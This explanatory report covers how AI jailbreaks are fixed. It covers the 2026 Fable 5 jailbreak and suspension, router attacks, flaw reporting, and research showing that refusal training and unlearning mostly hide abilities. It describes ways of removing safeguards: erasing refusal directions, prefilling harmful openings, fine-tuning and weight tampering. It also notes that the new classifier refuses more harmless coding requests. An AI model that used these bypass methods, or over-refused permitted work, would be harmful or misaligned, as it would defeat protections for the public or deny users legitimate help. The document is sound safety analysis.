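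Two statements in the policies are relevant, but neither says whether older hosted versions get the fix. Anthropic defines a Legacy model as one that "will no longer receive updates". It never changes the weights behind a model name, so the updates must be to something else, but it doesn't say what. No Claude model had this label in early December 2026. Microsoft states that once a model is generally available, its weights are fixed and security patches to the software that runs it "don't affect outputs". Such a patch could keep an intruder out of the server, but it wouldn't stop a jailbreak, because that requires changing or blocking the output.

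### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026 Anthropic used a new classifier to fix a reported jailbreak of one of its models. The US government's response to the report had already taken the model off the market. Most of the public information about the case comes from Anthropic.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with what the company called its strongest safeguards so far. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using those abilities.

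The government's export-control directive, a legal restriction on giving foreigners access to a technology, arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

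The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement, on the day of the order, mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The exploit code is mentioned only in the fuller account at the end of the month.

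Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

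This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already get, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Amazon's researchers had shown what the technique did on some examples, and it might also have worked on a harder target, where Fable 5 would have outperformed the older models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe any attempts to push the technique further.

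The government had reason to worry even if this particular output was harmless. Within three days of the release, it knew that outsiders had bypassed some of the safeguards on a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release without restrictions. Anthropic had also acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who sees a new bypass can't immediately tell whether it is an isolated gap or the start of a wider failure, and the model stays in use while they wait to find out.

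Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be cause to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The objection is a strong criticism of the procedure, but it doesn't show that officials could have known on 12 June how narrow the technique was.

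During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks reworded attacks. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

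The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Many users had complained before the suspension that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. They now get more refusals so that Anthropic can block something a much weaker model could do, according to the company's own tests.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day under the same name. Anthropic describes the change as an improved classifier and mentions no retraining of the model. Existing customers therefore got the fix without moving to a new version. The case shows that a provider can fix a hosted model in under three weeks. It gives little indication of what happens to a two-year-old version, because Fable 5 was still the company's newest public model and the government was watching.

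### When a different model answers

A user who picks a model by name may get an answer from another one. Many services use a router, a program that decides which model should handle each request. It might send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard questions to a larger, more expensive one. A fallback is a routing rule that sends a request to another model when the first can't or shouldn't answer it.

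When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request was blocked by mistake can still get help, and an attacker gets a less capable model. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the switch limits an attacker very little, since Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It limits them much more on the difficult attacks that Anthropic most wants to prevent, where Fable 5 is far more capable.

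The same arrangement could do harm if the older model had weaker safeguards and could provide what the attacker wanted. In August 2025 Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security testing, claimed that certain wordings could make ChatGPT's GPT-5 router pass a request to a weaker and less protected model. The company was testing from outside, however, and could not directly observe which model had answered.

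*RerouteGuard* (2026) tested existing routers more systematically, using attacks that add specially chosen text to the start of a request to change where the router sends it. An attacker might do this to raise the provider's costs, give users worse answers or get around safety measures. The routers were vulnerable, above all to attacks that raised costs.

The paper confirms that an outsider can influence a router, but its strongest results concern attacks that raise costs by pushing easy requests towards the expensive model. Adversa's claim requires pushing a harmful request towards a weaker model. The paper also doesn't establish that ChatGPT's router behaved as Adversa claimed. Whichever way the router errs, a provider can reduce the danger by running the same classifier on every request.

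### How people record a flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number, and the record names the affected product and usually the affected versions. An administrator can look up the number to check whether a particular machine needs a patch.

Providers can fix many flaws in the software around an AI model on their own servers. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to extract data from its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. The company had already fixed it on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. Some of the browsing and memory flaws in Tenable's HackedGPT report are similar.

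A jailbreak is harder to catalogue. It may work in 30% of attempts on one version and 5% on the next, and a slight rewording can change both figures. Listing the second version as "fixed" would mislead people, so a useful record would have to give each version's success rate and the test conditions.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form that includes the version of the system they tested. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw may affect, because a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on another's. The system could also send reports to cloud companies that still sell an older version, though the provider would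 still have to decide whether to fix the flaw.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which gives researchers a reason to go to the developer first. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. The announcement named only that model and did not similarly invite researchers to look for weaknesses in older Claude models.

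The Fable 5 dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it described in June 2026 has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
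- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and how few attempts an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on capability gain. The company hasn't published scores for the other three.

Jailbreaks of old models would tend to score lower on capability gain as better tools become widely available, and higher on discoverability as people share them online. Capability gain is close to marginal risk, and it gives developers a defensible reason to fix their newest models first. A company that relied heavily on this criterion might leave a well-known jailbreak unfixed in an old version for as long as it sold that version.

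### Why outsiders can't tell which versions a fix covers

None of the four criteria covers which versions a jailbreak affects, and announcements of fixes often leave this unclear too. The same model can also have different safeguards depending on where people use it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it said that API deployments "require different safeguards" from those in ChatGPT, though it didn't say they were weaker. A test in ChatGPT therefore can't show how the model behaves in the API, and testing both wouldn't cover a copy that Microsoft or AWS serves.

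An outside tester can see only whether an attack failed. The model may have refused, a classifier may have blocked the request, or a router may have sent it to another model. Some services notify the user when this happens, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's fallback, but others may not. If an attack worked last month and fails today on a version whose weights haven't changed, the provider has probably changed something other than the weights, though the difference could be chance unless the tester made enough attempts both times.

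Repeatedly testing a jailbreak looks like an attack. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and aims to detect and shut down successful ones quickly. An honest tester without an agreement may lose their account before collecting enough results.

Comparisons between old and new versions have also become harder to control. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero to get nearly repeatable answers, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API. Even under earlier API versions, its recent models accept only the default temperature. Testers can compensate by asking each question more times, but this costs more and makes a ban more likely.

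The provider could answer the question much more easily, because it knows which classifier runs in front of each version on its own servers. For each fix, it could publish the versions, products and resellers covered, along with the success rate of the reported attack before and after the fix.

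## What does fine-tuning change when it fixes a behaviour?

A classifier can protect an old version of a model without changing its weights, while training a new version does change them. Studies of open-weight models mostly suggest that fine-tuning makes the unwanted answers a jailbreak exposed much less likely but leaves most of what produced them in place. The clearest of these studies are from 2023 and 2024, and later work has complicated their account of how refusal works inside a model.

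### How developers train a model to refuse

Training usually has three steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes them before proposing a shortcut. First, the developer fine-tunes the base (or pre-trained) model on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Each example makes the model slightly more likely to produce the words in it.

Next, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. Developers usually assume that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 1/(1 + exp(−gap)) of the time, where the gap is the difference between the two scores. People are then evenly split when the gap is 0, and pick the lower-scoring answer about once in 22,000 choices when it is 10.

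In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores wrongly, or give nearly the same answer every time. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood after the first step. Training then tries to maximise

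average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when they match. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

For a request x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), the ideal solution is

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. To see why, call the right-hand side the target. For any one request, the quantity to maximise equals β × log Z(x) − β × KL(new model ‖ target). Training can't affect the first term, so the best it can do is match the target exactly, which makes the second term zero.

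Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims for the same solution but learns directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the same formula.

### From one in five to one in 88,000

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.8. The harmful answer's reward is 10 units lower than the refusal's, and β is 1. Before training, the odds of a harmful answer are 1 to 4. Training multiplies them by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000, so the new odds are about 1 to 88,000.

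The harmful answer has become extremely rare, but no finite reward can bring its probability to zero, because the formula multiplies the old probability by a positive number. How rare it becomes also depends heavily on the penalty, β. If the developer doubles β to 2, the harmful answer appears about once in 600 attempts, and at β = 0.5 about once in two billion.

These figures apply to one wording of the request. A reworded request is a different x, with its own old probabilities and rewards. If the reward model does not classify the reworded request as harmful and scores both answers equally, the formula gives each answer the same probability it had in the reference model. That would produce the pattern Liu and colleagues found in the small Qwen models, which came to refuse plain harmful questions after training but barely improved under automated attacks.

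The formula is an idealisation. It assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each request separately, but a real model computes all of them from the same weights. Safety training can therefore make the model worse at an unrelated task, such as sorting film reviews. The reward model is also only an estimate based on a limited number of human choices, and real training stops before it reaches the result the formula describes.

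Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to give an answer without removing the underlying knowledge. For example, a bilingual model trained to reply only in French might retain all its ability in English. To find out whether an ability remains, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity or try to bring the old behaviour back.

### A thin layer over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in models small enough that they knew what each one had learned. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one.

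The evidence suggests that fine-tuning left the model's ability to count a's in place and added a small part that changed how the model used it. The researchers call this part a wrapper. The fine-tuned model no longer reported the number of a's, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could still read that number. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model became good at counting a's again.

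In an experiment closer to a real fix, the researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After one form of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in training. The researchers then trained both models to write twists, and the fine-tuned model learned faster. After 30 training steps, 56% of its stories contained a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%.

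Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers scored very few stories each time, so the figures are rough. But all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 steps, although four had started ahead. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up with most of the six.

Jain and colleagues found exceptions too. They mostly used a low learning rate, as is usual in fine-tuning, so each training step changed the weights very little. With a higher rate, fine-tuning sometimes altered the original computation. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities, which does not rule out that heavier training could.

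None of these models had been through preference training, which developers use to make chatbots safe. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied its effect on GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They first identified groups of weights that made offensive words more likely, then used DPO, a preference-training method, to train the model on pairs of offensive and inoffensive text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, an automated detector's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

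Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights that promoted offensive words. It made tiny adjustments throughout the model, which together shifted its internal activity so that it triggered those weights less often. When the researchers made seven of them easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before fine-tuning. The model's general ability to predict text stayed the same.

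Both studies found that the old ability survived, but Jain and colleagues found a local change that they could remove, while Lee and colleagues found one spread across the whole model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the KL penalty, which discourages large changes and is absent from ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test this, and the models and tasks also differed. Toxicity in GPT-2 is also very different from refusal in a chatbot, since the model was never trained to refuse anything.

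*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why old behaviour returns so easily. Developers pre-train a model on far more text than they later use for safety training. According to the paper's theorem, a small amount of further training on other data worsens the model's fit to both earlier sets of data, but the fit to the safety data worsens faster, roughly in proportion to how many times larger the pre-training data is. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger, the fit to the safety data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

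"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares a model to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one. The weak spring represents the small fine-tuning dataset, and the stiff one represents the much larger pre-training dataset. In the paper's experiments, when safety-tuned models were trained further on unsafe data, their safety performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off as they approached their pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data.

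The theorem is not a reliable way to predict actual rates, because it treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, while real safety training comes after pre-training. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical pattern. The experiments are better evidence. If the trend with model size continues, fixes made by fine-tuning will be easier to undo in the largest models, where they matter most.

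### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied where in an answer safety training has its effect by comparing the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with the pre-trained models they came from. They measured how far each pair's predictions differed at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that.

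The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Training can reduce this probability to one in 88,000 just by making the opening less likely. Once a harmful answer has begun, the model may be almost as likely to continue it as it was before training.

Llama 2 began its responses to 96% of the harmful requests tested with one of two stock refusal phrases. Those phrases accounted for much of its safety. The pre-trained Llama model had no safety training, but when researchers made it begin with a refusal phrase, its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they gave the chat models the start of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

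An ideally trained model would tend to break off a harmful answer even after starting it, because a reward model would presumably score that higher than carrying on. Qi and colleagues give two reasons why real training doesn't produce this behaviour. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful one. And in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalise.

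Further fine-tuning also has its largest effect on those first tokens. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Training it on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised the rate to 23.4%, but the same training barely affected Gemma. The risk of undoing a fix by accident therefore depends on the model.

### How much of the model carries refusal

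At each token, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers often find that one combination of these numbers, called a direction, tracks a concept such as whether a review is positive. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average internal state on harmful instructions with its average on harmless ones.

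"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that every chat model it tested had a single direction in its activations linked to refusal. When the researchers erased this direction, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused even harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

Editing the weights made the same effect permanent. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the three edited Qwen models complied 78% to 84% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% of requests with Meta's standard system prompt and 61% to 80% without it, and anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the prompt.

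The edited models kept nearly all their other abilities. In the largest model from each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 points, possibly because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for proprietary or later models. Part of it has held up in two small, newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in much the same way, and adding or removing it had the expected effect. This was only a preliminary check for a different experiment.

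Other work challenges the idea that there is only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do, and found that each had its own direction. But pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, and several components of refusal remained after the researchers erased one direction. They conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features that shape the style of each. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal.

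These findings correct the 2024 account by showing that refusal involves more than one direction. Erasing one direction was still enough to stop most refusals in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The additional directions may also give an attacker more ways to bypass refusal.

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction stood for refusal itself or for something like danger. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues have since separated the two, finding one signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, so the model complied with requests it still represented as harmful.

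*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts produce different internal patterns even in pre-trained models with no safety training and in a Llama model with refusal removed. The difference therefore doesn't depend on safety training. It may partly reflect style, since jailbreak prompts often look unlike ordinary requests. The researchers also caution that the layers where the difference is clearest don't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

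### Attempts to make the fix go deeper

If safety training is shallow because it never teaches models to recover from a bad start, developers can add examples of recovery. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, with example answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal within the first 100 tokens. They added ordinary instructions to keep the model useful, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives the attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

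| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text to add to the request, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same search, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the settings that control randomness, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying those settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

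The extra training clearly helped against all three kinds of attack. It helped consistently against supplied openings, which closely resemble the new training examples, but much less against the automated search, which still succeeded almost one time in five. The model given this training also kept its safeguards better when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo them.

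*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later reported a similar result from preference training arranged in stages, which it compared with standard DPO on three models. Over the whole answer, the staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as DPO. The improvement was almost as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect. The models also resisted supplied openings better. How many tokens deep safety training reaches therefore depends on the training method, which developers can change.

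Qi and colleagues also tried to protect the first few tokens during later fine-tuning by adding a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions there. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. For Gemma it was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could impose this penalty on every job. The penalty doesn't protect downloaded weights, because whoever holds them chooses how to train them.

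Another approach is to monitor the model's internal state for signs that its answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even while the model continues to write it. They are hard to read from the answer's own tokens, but they show up when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the internal state at that point. A provider could use this reading to stop an answer partway through. The finding also limits the claim that safety training is shallow. The training's effect on the output may fade after a few tokens, but the model's internal state still differs between harmful and harmless text much further in.

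Kadali and Papalexakis used a model's internal patterns to decide which of its layers to skip when it received a suspicious prompt. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with refusal removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of ordinary prompts. The result shows that a defence can work even after someone has removed refusal from the weights. Like a classifier, however, it protects only copies whose operators choose to run it.

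Researchers have also proposed training methods to keep safeguards working after someone changes the weights, including some that target internal representations. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that none of these methods had been proven robust. One may still turn out to work, but a developer who releases weights today can't rely on that.

### How far "patched" means "suppressed"

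There is strong evidence that refusal training suppresses behaviour and leaves general abilities in place in open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal in 13 of these models with almost no loss of other abilities. The experiments on letter counting, children's stories and GPT-2 help explain why, but those systems are too simple to show what happens in a modern chatbot.

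The published evidence on hosted models comes only from their behaviour. Murphy and colleagues used customer fine-tuning services to undo the safeguards of several OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The harmful behaviour came back after little training, which suggests that the companies had suppressed it, though the test can't show how. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, are now well behind the best.

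None of these studies looked inside a leading hosted model of 2026, and such models may differ in ways that matter. For example, many now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to recover from a bad start than Llama 2 had. Only the developers of these models can run the same tests on the weights.

The studies show that fine-tuning a model to refuse is poor evidence that it has lost an ability. In most of these tests, though, a judge scored whether the model complied or wrote something harmful, without checking whether its instructions would work. An edited model may willingly answer a question about weapons but get it wrong because it never learned the answer. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a model had a dangerous ability, and whether unlearning or filtering the training data removed one.

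Jain and colleagues' experiment with plot twists suggests how a developer could check whether an ability has survived a fix. The developer could retrain a copy of the patched model on a small amount of relevant data and see whether it regains the ability much faster than a model that never had the ability learns it. If it does, the ability probably survived the fix.

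## Can a dangerous capability be removed instead of hidden?

Refusal training leaves most of a model's abilities in place, so researchers have looked for ways to remove dangerous ones. Most methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model have turned out to only hide it, and a little retraining brings it back. Leaving the relevant material out of the training data works much better, at least in small models, but a developer can only do that before training the model.

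### How unlearning works

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove particular knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) describes the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training from scratch is very expensive, so unlearning methods aim for the same result with a short round of fine-tuning. The developer supplies a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set of material the model should still know, such as general biology.

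One family of methods pushes down the probability of the unwanted answers. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. A method called gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, by minimising

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where a larger α gives more protection to the knowledge the developer wants to keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a relative of DPO that trains the model away from rejected answers.

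The other family of methods scrambles the model's internal representations of a topic. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activity in some of the model's layers when it processes text about the forbidden topic, and keeps the activity on other topics close to what it was. Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, pushes the activity on harmful text into directions unrelated to the original ones. After either method, the model's answers to questions on the topic are about as accurate as guesses.

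Most of these studies measure success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but not the dangerous details. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model can therefore score in the forties on those questions with very little knowledge of biology.

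### The relearning test

A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer reach it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if a different true answer would have led to the same final weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

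I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much knowledge remains in a real model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and try to make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on 80% of the facts and test it on the other 20%. The retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if it gets them right again, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

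Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly before unlearning, 27% after it, and 60% after retraining on other facts. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's accuracy was 40 points above chance at first, then 2, then 35. Retraining therefore brought it back to 35/40, or 87.5%, of its original above-chance accuracy.

Deeb and Roger use a simpler recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stays at 65%, the rate in this example is 60/65, or 92%. This measure overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. A model that had lost all the facts would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38%.

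Even if the held-out facts don't come back, they may still be in the weights. For example, a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some doesn't help with the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

### What brief retraining brings back

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. The material to be unlearned included the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and a selection of WMDP questions. In each run they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They counted unlearning only if it lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

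Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from pre-training. In the invented example, a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, or about 80% of the original above-chance ability. More aggressive unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

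The researchers got a different result with facts the model had learned recently. They fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people, then tried to remove the birthdays. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all the information. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it removes older knowledge.

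Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model. They measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and, in the last row, on general knowledge.

| | Original model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
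| After the protection | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After retraining on ten retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After erasing directions in the internal activity | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge before any attack | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The retain set excludes the forbidden material, so ten examples from it could not have retaught the model the answers. RMU did the least damage to general knowledge but was the easiest to undo, even easier than refusal training. Retraining on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge, whichever of the three methods had been used.

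The unlearning methods made the correct answers harder to read from the model's intermediate layers than refusal training did, but most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The evidence that the knowledge remained is strongest for RMU, because its recovered scores are far above the 46% that a model could get by choosing the longest answer. Some of NPO's recovery, especially the 45.1%, could reflect better guessing.

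Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved copies at several stages, which gave them 65 models, including one that other researchers had published. They tried 11 attacks on each model, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or internal activity. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for the best version from each of five methods, along with a score for the quality of longer conversations.

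| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

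Unlearning can be useful on a hosted model even if it only hides knowledge. A customer who can only send text is limited to prompt attacks, and the best of these raised accuracy under representation rerouting by just two points. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can raise it by 40 points.

The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of this retraining used papers from the forget set, so it could in principle have taught the model something new, but one step on 64 examples is very unlikely to teach it a subject.

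Researchers are still looking for an unlearning method that passes the relearning test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's version of the test on Llama 3.1 8B to compare a new method with existing ones.

### Training against the attacker

TAR did much better than the other methods in the tampering tests, but Che and colleagues' version of it could barely hold a conversation. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. It first applies an ordinary safeguard, then simulates an attacker who tries to remove it. In each round, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker might. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. A second part of the training is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

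The researchers first tried to maximize the attacker's loss, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about the next word worked better and eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and the attacks raised it to an average of 35.2%. With RMU, the same attacks raised the score from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR's averages after the attacks were lower still for chemistry (27.1%) and cybersecurity (28.6%).

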